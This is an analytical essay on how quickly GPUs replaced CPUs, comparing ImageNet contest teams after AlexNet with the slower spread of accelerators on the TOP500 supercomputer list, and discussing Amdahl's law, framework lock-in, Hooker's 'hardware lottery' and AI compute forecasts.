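The second row corrects for the uneven spacing of the contests. The 2012 results came out in October, the 2013 results on 14 November, according to ImageNet, and the 2014 results on 18 August, so the gaps were about 13 and nine months. The last row shows what would happen if Amsterdam had used a GPU again in 2012, though the team's description for that year does not mention one.

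Three points are also too few to tell whether the rise followed a logistic curve. On a logistic curve the log-odds rise at a constant rate, but here the rate fell by more than half, or by about 40% after correcting for the dates. An abrupt jump followed by a slow approach to 100% would fit as well, since most of the rise happened between two contests, with no measurements in between.

A third problem is that the teams changed. The contest drew 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them were new. Of the six teams that entered without a deep network in 2012, only three came back. Oxford and Amsterdam used convolutional networks in 2013, and Tokyo followed in 2014. So every team known to have faced the choice of whether to switch to deep networks did so within two years, but there were only three. The rest of the increase came from people who joined after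 AlexNet had won, many presumably because of it.

The teams were not all independent. In 2014 the Chinese University of Hong Kong entered two teams with identical members, and one researcher from Southeast University in China belonged to three teams.

### Separating two changes

The contest figures combine two changes. Computer vision researchers took up deep networks, and people who used deep networks took up GPUs. Leaving aside the few teams that used GPUs for something else, the share of teams that trained on GPUs is the product of two shares:

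share using GPUs = share using deep networks × share of deep-network users who trained on GPUs

In 2012, one of the seven teams used a deep network, and that team used GPUs. In 2014, 35 of 36 teams used deep networks, and at most 34 of those 35 used GPUs if Google is not counted as a GPU user. Almost all of the growth from 14% to 94% therefore came from the spread of deep networks, because the share of deep-network teams with GPUs was close to 100% from the start. Nvidia's series is a good record of how fast vision researchers changed their method, but it contains very little information about how fast people who were already training networks gave up CPUs.

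Estimating the second change alone requires looking at groups that used deep networks before October 2012. The traffic sign contest of August 2011 provides a small sample that was not selected by hardware. Two of the leading teams, from Lugano and New York University, used convolutional networks. Milakov's table of the results includes the note "trained using GPUs" for Lugano's networks but not for New York University's. If that note is reliable, one of the two teams used GPUs.

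Published papers give a higher share. By the end of 2010, groups at Stanford, Bonn, Innsbruck, Lugano, Toronto and Montreal had written programs that trained networks on GPUs, and Microsoft's speech researchers were using GPUs by 2012. New York University's traffic sign entry and Google's DistBelief did not use them, so the count is seven groups out of nine. But this sample favours GPUs, because groups that wrote GPU programs usually published papers about them, while groups that kept their old CPU code had nothing to announce. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) has the same bias. It credits GPUs with speeding up training "by a factor of 50 and more" and with helping to win contests, so it concentrates on the groups that had them.

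If half of deep-network users used GPUs in August 2011 and 90% to 95% did in November 2013, the log-odds of using one rose by 2.2 to 2.9 in two and a quarter years. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes between three and a half and four and a half years, about twice as long as in Nvidia's series. This estimate is weak because the 2011 share comes from only two teams. If New York University had also used a GPU, that share would have been 100%, with no rise to measure. But the range agrees with the dates of the papers, since GPU training of networks was rare before 2009 and normal by 2013.

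People who already needed the computing took up GPUs more slowly than those who had never trained a network. One likely reason is that the newcomers had no CPU programs to give up. Someone who took up convolutional networks in 2013 could download cuda-convnet, which ran only on GPUs, and copy AlexNet's design. Someone already training networks in 2010 had to write CUDA routines and abandon working code for a speedup that researchers still disputed.

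### Speech, language and published records

No one seems to have published a yearly count for speech recognition like the one Nvidia published for images. Chetlur and colleagues cite three papers on GPU training for speech but don't give the share of teams that used GPUs. Of the four groups that reviewed their results together in 2012, Microsoft's trained on GPUs and Google's had both GPUs and DistBelief, so the field was split at the time of AlexNet. At least some speech researchers moved to GPUs before most vision researchers did, because they had adopted deep networks earlier.

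Language research was slower to move to GPUs. In January 2013, three months after AlexNet won, Google published one of the largest neural networks for language, which it had trained on CPUs with DistBelief. Training took about 2.6 quintillion operations, five times as many as AlexNet. Epoch AI's *training cluster size*, which lists the amount of hardware behind large models, gives 180 processors for Google's model. The only other model in its leading series between 2008 and 2015 is the Lugano group's 2011 network, with four processors. Two models are too few to calculate an adoption share for those years.

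Epoch AI's wider database of AI models has a field for training hardware, according to its documentation, but developers often leave the hardware out of their papers. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* reports that the field is filled in for 38% of the database's closed models, those whose weights the developer has not released. Hugging Face's own search found no hardware information for at least 40% of top models.

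Counting the papers that name a GPU has the same weakness. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) checked papers from three language processing conferences in years when Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the dominant cards. A GPU model was named in 54.8% of the papers at EMNLP, 50.2% at ACL and 31.1% at NAACL. Hardly anyone was training language models on CPUs by then, so a count of named cards would miss roughly half to two-thirds of the papers that used GPUs.

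In the 2013 ImageNet descriptions, six of the 11 teams that clearly had convolutional networks (55%) mentioned a GPU. That is about the same rate as at EMNLP, where nearly all the authors would have used one. Almost every deep-network team in 2013 may therefore have had a GPU, but the count would also fit if only the teams that mentioned GPUs had them and the rest used CPUs.

### Where CPUs stayed in use

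Companies with large CPU clusters had the least reason to switch to GPUs quickly. The clearest example is Google, which trained its winning 2014 ImageNet network on CPUs the same year it reportedly bought $130 million of GPUs.

CPUs also did part of the work in systems with GPUs. A 2014 team from Singapore and Paris ran its networks on a GPU cluster to turn each image into a list of numbers, then tuned the rest of its system on a CPU cluster. The servers that Nvidia and IBM lent to contest teams in 2015 each had two Intel Xeon CPUs and two Tesla K80 cards. A CPU still had to load the images and prepare each batch, as it had for AlexNet.

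CPUs were most competitive at running networks after training, as Google had shown in 2011 with its 8-bit speech program. Phones and other small devices handled one request at a time and had tight power limits.

In early 2015, an Nvidia engineer tested Caffe on the Jetson TK1, a small board that combines a CPU and a GPU and draws at most about 12.5 watts. Classifying a photograph took an average of 1.3 seconds with the GPU and 5.6 seconds without it, so the GPU was 4.3 times as fast. The test used only five photographs and Caffe's standard CPU code, which was slow.

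The times also include much more than the network's arithmetic. Milakov gives the board's GPU a peak of 326 billion operations per second. One forward pass through AlexNet takes about 1.4 billion operations, so ten crops of the same photograph would need less than 50 milliseconds at that speed. Most of the 1.3 seconds must have gone on other steps or on running far below peak. For an occasional photograph on a small device, the rest of the program mattered more than the choice of chip.

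## 2008 to 2014: the same chips spread more slowly in scientific supercomputing

Scientists who simulate weather, aircraft or molecules could buy the same Nvidia chips as neural-network researchers, but they had decades' worth of programs written for CPUs, and their field changed hardware far more slowly. In November 2012, the month after AlexNet won, 12% of the supercomputers on the TOP500 list had accelerators, which are chips, usually GPUs, that take over heavy arithmetic from CPUs. By Nvidia's count, 15% of ImageNet teams used GPUs that year. Two years later, the shares had risen to 15% of supercomputers and 95% of ImageNet teams.

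### Accelerators on the TOP500 list

The TOP500's editors have ranked the world's 500 most powerful computers every June and November since 1993. They measure power by speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations.

| November list | Machines with accelerators | Share of the 500 | With Nvidia GPUs | With other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 or 28 | 3% or 6% | 10 | 7 or 18 |
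| 2011 | 39 | 8% | no figure | no figure |
| 2012 | 62 | 12% | 50 | 3 AMD, 2 Cell, 7 Xeon Phi |
| 2013 | 53 | 11% | 38 | 2 AMD, 13 Xeon Phi |
| 2014 | 75 | 15% | 50 | 3 AMD, 25 Xeon Phi |

The 2014 columns add up to more than 75 because four machines combined Nvidia GPUs with Intel's Xeon Phi.

Accelerated machines on the earlier lists included Roadrunner at Los Alamos, which in 2008 became the first computer to pass one petaflop/s, or a million billion operations per second. It used IBM's Cell chip, which was related to the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. China's Tianhe-1, at No. 5 in November 2009, paired Intel CPUs with AMD GPUs, according to TOP500 (2009).

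The 2010 total depends on how many Cell machines one counts. TOP500's *Highlights* (2010) gives 28 systems with "GPU technology", and The Register's *Top 500 supers* (2010) reports that 16 of those used Cell chips. TOP500's press release for the same list, *China Grabs Supercomputing Leadership Spot in Latest Ranking of World's Top 500* (2010), gives 17 systems, six of them with Cell chips. Both counts include ten machines with Nvidia GPUs.

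The later figures come from The Register's *Accelerators tag team in Top500 supercomputer CPU smackdown* (2012) and TOP500's *Highlights* (2013 and 2014). The number of machines with Nvidia GPUs was 50 in November 2012, fell to 38, and was back at 50 in November 2014. Over those two years, the growth in accelerated machines came from Intel's Xeon Phi, an accelerator with dozens of simplified CPU cores. Programmers could compile existing C and Fortran programs for it, which may be one reason buyers chose it, though making them run fast still took work.

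Accelerated machines tended to be large, so they made up a larger share of the list's total speed than of its machines. Tianhe-2 in China, which used Xeon Phi, reached 33.9 petaflop/s, and Titan in the United States, which used Nvidia GPUs, reached 17.6. The list totalled 250 petaflop/s in November 2013 and 309 a year later, according to Planet 3DNow!'s *China's Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot on Fourth Consecutive TOP500 List*. These two machines supplied a fifth of the total in 2013 and a sixth in 2014, so accelerated machines as a group supplied at least that much. By November 2015 more than 100 accelerated machines supplied 143 petaflop/s, over a third of the total, according to an Nvidia announcement in R&D World's *Accelerator Use Surges in World's Top Supercomputers* (2015).

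### Tianhe-1A and Titan

GPUs reached the top of the TOP500 list in November 2010, two years before AlexNet. Tianhe-1A, at a national centre in Tianjin, ran at 2.57 petaflop/s with 14,336 Intel Xeon processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs. It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list, and researchers used it for oil exploration and simulating large aircraft, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2010*. HPCwire's *GPGPUs, China Take the Lead in TOP500* (2010) reported that three of the top four machines used Nvidia GPUs.

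Tianhe-1A held first place for one edition of the TOP500 list. Fujitsu's K computer in Japan overtook it in June 2011 and by November ran four times as fast, at 10.51 petaflop/s. TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) emphasizes that K, unlike other recent large systems, used no accelerators. IBM's Sequoia, which led the list in June 2012, also had no accelerators.

Titan returned a GPU machine to first place on the TOP500 list in November 2012. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had replaced Jaguar with Titan in October, the month of AlexNet's win, according to ORNL (2012). TOP500's *Highlights* (2012) gives Titan's Linpack speed as 17.59 petaflop/s and calls it one of the most energy-efficient systems on the list. But The Register reported that Titan reached only 65% of its theoretical peak, compared with 81% for Sequoia. Titan's peak was about a third higher than Sequoia's, but its Linpack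 result was only 8% higher.

Linpack was also an easy test for a GPU, because most of its work is multiplying full matrices, as in neural-network training. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), who edit the list, wrote in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that Linpack depends mainly on arithmetic speed and hardly at all on memory speed. They never meant it to stand in for real programs. Since 1993 the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding scientific programs, had run on average at half the Linpack speed of that year's fastest machine.

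### What scientists had to rewrite

Many scientific programs were written in Fortran, a language from the 1950s. In 2019 The Next Platform noted that newer supercomputer programs were increasingly in C or C++, but that plenty of Fortran remained and would for "a long, long time". Because CUDA extended C, moving a Fortran routine to a GPU meant rewriting it in C or using a separate compiler, then rearranging the routine's data to suit the GPU's memory. Developers usually had to keep the CPU version too, for users without GPUs.

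Scientific programs also often need double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits, while neural networks train well with 32 bits. Linpack results for the TOP500 use double precision (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*, 2020). Climate models, fluid dynamics and fusion simulations still depend on it, according to StorageReview's *AMD Powers 4 of the Top 10 on the June 2026 TOP500* (2026).

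Early GPUs were slow at double-precision arithmetic. The GTX 280 had only one double-precision unit in each of its 30 multiprocessors, so its peak was about 78 billion operations per second, roughly 1.5 times the Core i7-960's 51 billion. Nvidia's Tesla cards of 2010 were much faster, but they cost several times as much as gaming cards of the same generation, which Nvidia limited to a fraction of the Teslas' double-precision speed. Krizhevsky could train AlexNet on two gaming cards partly because he did not need double precision.

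The third difficulty was that scientific programs spread their running time over many routines. A weather model, for example, computes winds, sunlight, clouds, rain and the exchange of heat with the ground, each with its own code. Training a neural network required fast GPU versions of only a few operations, and Nvidia's matrix library already covered the most important one.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the part of a program that cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a program spends a share p of its running time in routines that can move to a faster chip, and the chip runs them s times as fast, the speedup of the whole program is

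S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A simulation that needs 100 hours on a CPU might spend 60 of them in routines that programmers can move to a GPU. If the GPU runs those routines 20 times as fast, they take three hours. The other 40 hours do not change, so the whole run takes 43 hours, about 2.3 times as fast as on the CPU alone.

A training program that spends 95 of its 100 hours in such routines finishes them in 4.75 hours. The other five hours bring the run to 9.75 hours, a speedup of about 10.3. For a convolutional network, 95% is a reasonable assumption because programmers could easily move pooling and most of the other small steps to the GPU along with the matrix products.

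| Speedup of the moved routines | Whole program, 60% moved | Whole program, 95% moved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 10.3 |
| 40 times | 2.4 | 13.6 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 20 |

The table also shows why faster GPUs did little for a program that had been only partly moved to them. Doubling the chip's speed advantage from 20 to 40 times raises the simulation's speedup by only 4%, but the training program's by a third. The simulation's owners could gain more by moving more routines. A tenfold speedup with the 20-fold chip would require moving routines that account for nearly 95% of the running time, including many that each save little time.

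In *GPU Acceleration of Numerical Weather Prediction*, published in 2008, John Michalakes and Manish Vachharajani moved one computationally intensive part of WRF, a widely used American weather model written mostly in Fortran, to an Nvidia 8800 GTX. That part ran about 20 times as fast on the card, but they expected the whole model to run only 1.3 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the part they moved must have taken about a quarter of the running time. Doubling the model's speed would have required moving code that took more than half of the running time.

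### How far existing code explains the gap

Both fields had the same GPUs and the same version of CUDA at any given date, so these can't explain why one moved faster. Improvements in the chips between 2010 and 2012 would have helped both. The age of the supercomputers doesn't explain much of the gap either, at least before 2012. Strohmaier and colleagues found that until then about 190 of the 500 machines dropped off with each new list, and the average machine was only 1.26 years old. If every new machine after November 2010 had come with accelerators, more than half of the list would have had them within about a year, but buyers kept choosing new machines without them.

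Existing code was one reason for the slower spread, but GPUs also gave many scientific programs a smaller speedup. Georgia Tech's particle simulation ran about as fast on eight CPU cores as on two GPUs, so programs like it would have gained little from a GPU even if someone had written them from scratch. Sim and colleagues warn that faster arithmetic may not help an application limited by its memory or network. The comparison with deep learning therefore gives only an upper limit on the delay that old code caused.

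The buyers differed too. A student could spend a few hundred dollars on a graphics card for one program, while a computing centre might spend tens of millions on a machine for hundreds of scientists. Most of those scientists would bring their own code, and the GPUs would sit idle whenever nobody had adapted a program to use them. An ImageNet team counted as a GPU user if it used one, but a supercomputer counts as accelerated even if many of its users run only on its CPUs, so the TOP500 figures may overstate how far scientists had moved to GPUs.

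Groups that trained neural networks before AlexNet also had CPU programs to replace, yet they seem to have moved to GPUs in roughly four years, far faster than the supercomputing centres. Their programs were much smaller and spent most of their running time on matrix multiplication. How quickly a field adopts a new chip probably depends less on how much code it has than on how much of that code it must rewrite to benefit.

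### The list in 2026

Accelerators did not reach half of the TOP500 systems until November 2025. The Next Platform reported then that accelerated machines held 86% of the list's total peak speed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) counted 276 of them in June 2026, up from 255 six months earlier. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) counted 291, or 58.2%, in November 2026.

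A logistic curve through 12.4% in 2012 and 58.2% in 2026 would take about 27 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about two years for the ImageNet teams. This comparison is rough because growth was uneven, with a fall in 2013.

The slow replacement of machines now limits how fast accelerators can spread. On the November 2026 list, 27 machines were new, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). At that pace, replacing all 500 would take about nine years. At least 15 of the 27 must have had accelerators, since the number of accelerated machines rose by 15.

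The fastest computer on the TOP500 list, LineShine in Shenzhen, runs entirely on Chinese-designed CPUs with 304 cores each, according to Dongarra (2026), a report by one of the list's editors. LineShine took first place in June 2026. It reaches 2.2 exaflop/s (2,200 petaflop/s) on Linpack, about 11% of the total for all 500 machines. The share of the list's total speed that comes from accelerated machines has therefore probably fallen since 2025, although the number of those machines has grown.

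## What the case says about how fast better hardware can spread

Supercomputing centres took until 2025 to put accelerators in half of the machines on the TOP500 list, while more than half of ImageNet teams were using GPUs within 13 months of AlexNet's win. A forecaster's estimate of adoption speed from the ImageNet case can change almost tenfold depending on the start and end dates chosen.

### How long the move took

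The table gives the years from each possible start to the two contests in which, by Milakov's figures, most teams used GPUs.

| Start | To 83% of teams, November 2013 | To 95% of teams, August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003, Microsoft's first patent application | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 2005, Microsoft's researchers publish their training speeds | about 8 | about 9 |
| June 2007, Nvidia's guide to CUDA | 6.4 | 7.2 |
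| June 2009, Stanford reports speedups of up to 73 times | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| May 2011, Lugano's first contest win | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| October 2012, AlexNet's win | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Counting from the earliest possible start dates makes the move to GPUs look slower than it was. In 2005 the best usable graphics card was at most 1.5 times as fast as a tuned CPU library, so researchers who ignored it lost very little. By June 2009 a large speedup for training had been published, though much of it came from comparing the GPU with a slow CPU program. Counting from then, the five years fall into three phases.

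| Phase | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First large speedup to decisive result | June 2009 to October 2012 | 3 years 4 months |
| Decisive result to majority | October 2012 to November 2013 | 13 months |
| Majority to nearly all | November 2013 to August 2014 | 9 months |

The first phase took almost two-thirds of the time, and faster chips were only one of the things the field lacked during it. ImageNet came out in 2009 but attracted little attention for its first couple of years, according to Understanding AI. Cuda-convnet did not appear until 2011, and dropout did not appear until 2012.

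The two later phases are about as short as the contest could measure. The organisers sent participants preliminary results on 8 October 2012 and published the full results on 13 October, according to the online history chapter *The ImageNet Smash* by KubeDojo. The next count of teams came 13 months later, so the second phase lasted at most 13 months. Interpolating with the logistic curve puts the halfway point in about May 2013, but nobody counted teams between contests.

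### Why it went quickly after 2012

GPUs were already on sale, and gamers had paid for their development. A team that wanted to copy AlexNet needed a few hundred dollars and a free slot in a computer.

A new kind of chip would take longer to reach most users than GPUs did, because it would first have to be designed and made. In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay written at Google, Hooker (2020) puts the cost of producing a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years, or 10 to 20 years for hardware made from new materials. If such a chip then spread as GPUs did after June 2009, nearly everyone would be using it seven to eight years after its designers began work, or 15 to 25 years with new materials. A company can rent out its chips so that customers don't have to buy them, as Google later did with its TPUs, but it still has to design and make them.

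The contest was also small, so a few dozen people could change almost the whole field by choosing what to use for their next entry. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the main frameworks now have millions of users. A new chip might spread without each of them choosing it, though, because a few companies now buy a large part of the world's AI chips, and any of them could move a lot of computing with one order.

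Most people who joined the contest after 2012 had no CPU training programs to abandon, but people who train networks today have plenty of code. Mince, Hooker and colleagues measured how well such code moves between chips. They sampled about 65 functions from each of three frameworks, taking the 20 most used plus others drawn at random from every level of popularity. They then ran each framework's own tests of those functions on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU.

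| Framework | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. Even among the most-used PyTorch functions, 46% failed on the TPU.

A real program would probably slow down less than these tests did when moved from a GPU to a TPU. The tests are small, so fixed overhead, such as compiling a function for the TPU, can take longer than the arithmetic. PyTorch's argsort, a sorting function, took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, but a convolution, which does far more arithmetic, took 46 and 67. The versions of the frameworks tested date from 2022 and 2023, and their developers may have fixed some of the failures since.

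JAX, which Google's engineers designed with TPUs in mind, ran 92% of its functions faster on the TPU. The lock-in therefore seems to come more from the frameworks than from the chips. A new chip maker could get around it with a good framework of its own, but users would still have to rewrite their programs.

Training still spends nearly all its time on a few routines, and this is true on any new chip that multiplies matrices well. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that a problem recast as a series of matrix multiplications can immediately use decades of work on compilers and chips.

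Chips built for other arithmetic lack this advantage. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) gives the example of Loihi, a neuromorphic chip that Intel introduced in 2017. Its design imitates nerve cells, and it supports on-chip learning while using very little power. Programmers have no short list of existing routines to port to such a chip, so researchers would have to find networks and training methods that suit it.

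Finally, a public contest showed everyone the gain at once. Rob Fergus of New York University called the 2012 result "a big surprise, and something that does not happen regularly in our field", according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*. He also said GPUs ran his team's models 50 times as fast as CPUs alone.

The ImageNet contest scored accuracy, not speed. Vision researchers took up GPUs because they wanted to copy a network that was impractical to develop without them. A new chip that trained the same networks at half the price would save money but would not produce a result like AlexNet's. To get such a result, the chip's makers would need a network that other people could not afford to train on GPUs.

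### Nvidia in Intel's old position

In 2009 most existing programs ran on CPUs. For neural networks, Nvidia's hardware now has the large stock of existing software. cuDNN was an early example, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) lists later additions to Nvidia's software and chips, including the Transformer Engine library and chip units for 16-bit numbers and small matrix products. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe a circle in which nobody uses a different kind of hardware because the software doesn't support it, and nobody adds support because it has no users.

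Spending on deep learning hardware has grown enormously since Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two gaming cards. By 2018, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the hardware for the largest training runs cost several million dollars. Nvidia's revenue rose from about $4 billion in the year to January 2014 to about $130 billion in the year to January 2025, most of it from data centres. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports that newer GPUs have generally cost more and used more energy, unlike CPUs in the late twentieth century. Large customers therefore have a much stronger reason to look for an alternative than anyone had in 2012, but they also have far more code tied to their current hardware.

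### Hooker's argument that the wrong hardware cost decades

Sara Hooker sees a long delay in the same history. She coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also lose because it doesn't suit them, and her main example is deep learning. By her dates, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and again in 1988, and used it to train convolutional networks in 1989. She writes that researchers widely accepted deep networks as a promising direction only three decades after most of these components were in place.

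Hooker blames the general-purpose computer. CPUs improved so predictably that a specialised chip was rarely worth building, because the next generation of CPUs soon caught up with it. But a CPU has limited bandwidth for fetching data, and matrix multiplication quickly uses it up. Several groups built parallel machines in the 1980s and 1990s, such as the Connection Machine of 1985. According to Hooker, most of those that came into use were better suited to the logic programs then popular in AI, and without a consumer market the builders could not afford to keep improving them.

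In "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker says she thinks software, as well as hardware, held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. In her account, deep learning got past these limits through a "hardware fluke", when people used game chips in a way their makers had not imagined. She compares this with Edison's phonograph, which he expected people to use for recording the last words of the dying, not popular music.

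She adds that GPUs and TPUs could now hold back other ideas, as CPUs held back neural networks. Her example is the capsule network, a design meant to fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as their trouble with rotated objects. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their operations are not matrix multiplications.

Coates and colleagues matched Google's 16,000 CPU cores with three servers, which had 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs in total. She writes that they used two CPU cores and four GPUs, which is close to the equipment of one of their servers. Even with the correct figures, the contrast with Google's cluster is very large.

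### Hooker's reading against the contest figures

The ImageNet contest suggests a more optimistic view, that people move off old hardware soon after someone clearly proves new hardware is better. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post with charts of these years, notes that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did in 2013, but that new techniques rarely take over so quickly.

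One test of Hooker's claim is how long researchers would have had to wait for CPUs to catch up with GPUs. If chips double in speed every two years, a GPU that is n times faster than a CPU is 2 × log₂ n years ahead.

| Comparison | GPU's advantage | Years of CPU progress |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in Intel's 2010 tests | 3.9 times | 3.9 |
| One of AlexNet's GTX 580s against a Core i7-960 with Intel's library | 5.3 times | 4.8 |
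| Stanford's largest network against the group's own CPU program | 73 times | 12.4 |

By this measure, using the wrong kind of chip put an expert programmer four or five years behind and someone with ordinary code about twelve. From the mid-2000s, CPUs gained speed mainly by adding cores, which programmers had to learn to use, so the real delay would have been somewhat longer, but still well short of three decades.

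The rest of the delay had other causes. In 1989 every kind of computer was too slow. A well-programmed CPU of 2009 would have needed about two months for AlexNet's training run, so with the same two-year doubling, a CPU of 1989 would have needed about 170 years. A parallel chip 73 times as fast would still have needed more than two years, and researchers would not have had ImageNet, dropout or most of the other things AlexNet depended on. Hooker herself stresses that a breakthrough needs several things to go right at once and that a single missing one can prevent it, which fits this history better than her emphasis on hardware does.

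Her best defence is that this calculation treats past investment in each kind of chip as fixed. If parallel chips had found a mass market in 1989, manufacturers would have had twenty more years to improve them. Nobody can test this, and she acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

The ImageNet teams are weak evidence that better hardware spreads quickly, because few of them were committed to CPUs. People who were already training networks took about four years to move to GPUs, and Google still used CPUs for its winning entry in 2014.

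The two views also measure different periods. Hooker measures the time from an idea's invention to its general acceptance, while the contest figures cover the time from a public proof to almost universal use. An idea can take a long time to gain acceptance and still spread quickly after a public proof.

### Replies to Hooker

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), a blog post, argues that the outcome was not arbitrary, because successful methods adapt general principles of intelligence, which brains and machines share, to whatever hardware is available. It also attributes the design of GPUs to physical constraints. For example, memory takes up chip area that designers want for arithmetic, so a GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch data. A brain has to run on 10 to 20 watts and uses slow, sparse connections instead.

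The author admits he states the case more strongly than he believes it. He also accepts much of Hooker's argument, agreeing that a method runs efficiently only on hardware that suits it closely enough, and that people have barely explored brain-like hardware.

Another reply is that researchers can influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The GPU history offers some support, since Ian Buck had worked on neural networks before he started CUDA. But Nvidia released cuDNN two years after AlexNet, when the market was already obvious.

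That order seems typical. *Vision-centric generative AI models* reports that chip makers adapted their accelerators only after a new class of models had become established, and that model designers rarely considered hardware limits beforehand. One reason is that a chip pays for itself only if people keep using it for the same purpose for more than about three years. Hooker makes the same point about chips, so the two sources disagree mostly about whether hardware limits influence model designers without their noticing.

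*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that the lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that already run well, as it did after AlexNet. It may also hold back methods such as text diffusion, an alternative to the transformer networks that suit current chips. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends the idea to a "software engineering lottery", in which companies' existing skills, code and tools help determine which ways of producing software with AI agents succeed.

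Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are not convinced that the lottery has ended just because almost everyone now uses similar chips and ideas can compete on equal terms. They argue that a method that needs a different chip never gets to compete. They would prefer to make successful specialised chips more general, as Nvidia did when it turned a graphics chip into one that could run other programs.

### What forecasters take from the episode

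People who forecast AI progress often treat 2012 as a turning point, but they mostly take growth rates and dates from it, and seldom look at how long one kind of chip took to replace another.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, part of the research group's study of sudden jumps in technology, estimates how many years of ordinary progress AlexNet was worth. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, the 2012 drop would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend.

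Cutting error from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so the group also tried other scales. The jump equaled four years of progress at the earlier rate using the logarithm of the error, and six using its reciprocal. Both results, and the one on the original scale, are below the group's ten-year threshold for a major discontinuity. However, the earlier trend is based on only two contests, and the comparison measures accuracy, so it provides no direct evidence about hardware.

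OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months from then until 2018. *AI and Compute*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also puts the change in 2012 and links it to AlexNet. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* finds a smaller change, from doubling about every 20 months to about every six, and dates its start to between 2010 and 2012.

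Moving from CPUs to GPUs explains only a small part of these trends. A GTX 580 was about five times as fast as a well-programmed CPU, a one-off gain of a little over two doublings, or about eight months of growth at OpenAI's rate. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to researchers using, and paying for, more chips at once.

The trend did not last either. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a later forum post, points out that continuing it would soon have required a training run with about 100 times the computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

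*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses an estimate of 5.2 for how much research spending improves chips, based on GPU data for 2006 to 2022. This means roughly that, over the long run, computing per dollar grows about five times as fast as research effort. The estimate describes how GPUs improved, not how fast CPU users adopted them.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues against people who stop worrying about AI because they think it needs a new paradigm. It lists landmark discoveries including modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots (2022) and step-by-step reasoning (2024), which are seven, five and two years apart. Dating deep learning from AlexNet (2012) instead would shorten the first gap to five years, so the apparent acceleration depends partly on which event counts as the breakthrough.

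Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, forecasts circumstances closer to AlexNet's. He expects a new, brain-like kind of AI to overtake language models, and guesses that one consumer gaming GPU could train it to human-level ability. Tens of thousands of groups around the world would then already have the necessary hardware. AlexNet shows that gaming cards can produce a decisive result, but Byrnes bases his estimate on his views about what the brain computes, which the history of GPUs can't confirm.

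In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that over 85% of the 100 fastest supercomputers used GPUs, which the company called a historic transition. In the full list of 500 that month, 255 machines had accelerators of any kind. If at least 85 of these were in the top 100, at most 170 of the other 400, or about 43%, had accelerators.

### Objections to generalising from it

People study the GPU because it succeeded. A fair sample of attempts to replace CPUs would include the Connection Machine, HipNet-1 from 1998 and an analog neural-network chip from 1991, all of which Hooker lists as short-lived. It would also include the Xeon Phi, which Intel abandoned a few years after it did well on the TOP500 list. The ImageNet figures show how fast a new chip spread once it had succeeded, but not how likely a new chip is to succeed.

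The GPU also existed before anyone needed it for neural networks. A forecast for a chip that is still only planned should therefore count from a comparable point, such as when Nvidia began work on CUDA in 2004 or 2005. From then, GPUs took nine or ten years to reach nearly universal use in the ImageNet contest, compared with 22 months from AlexNet.

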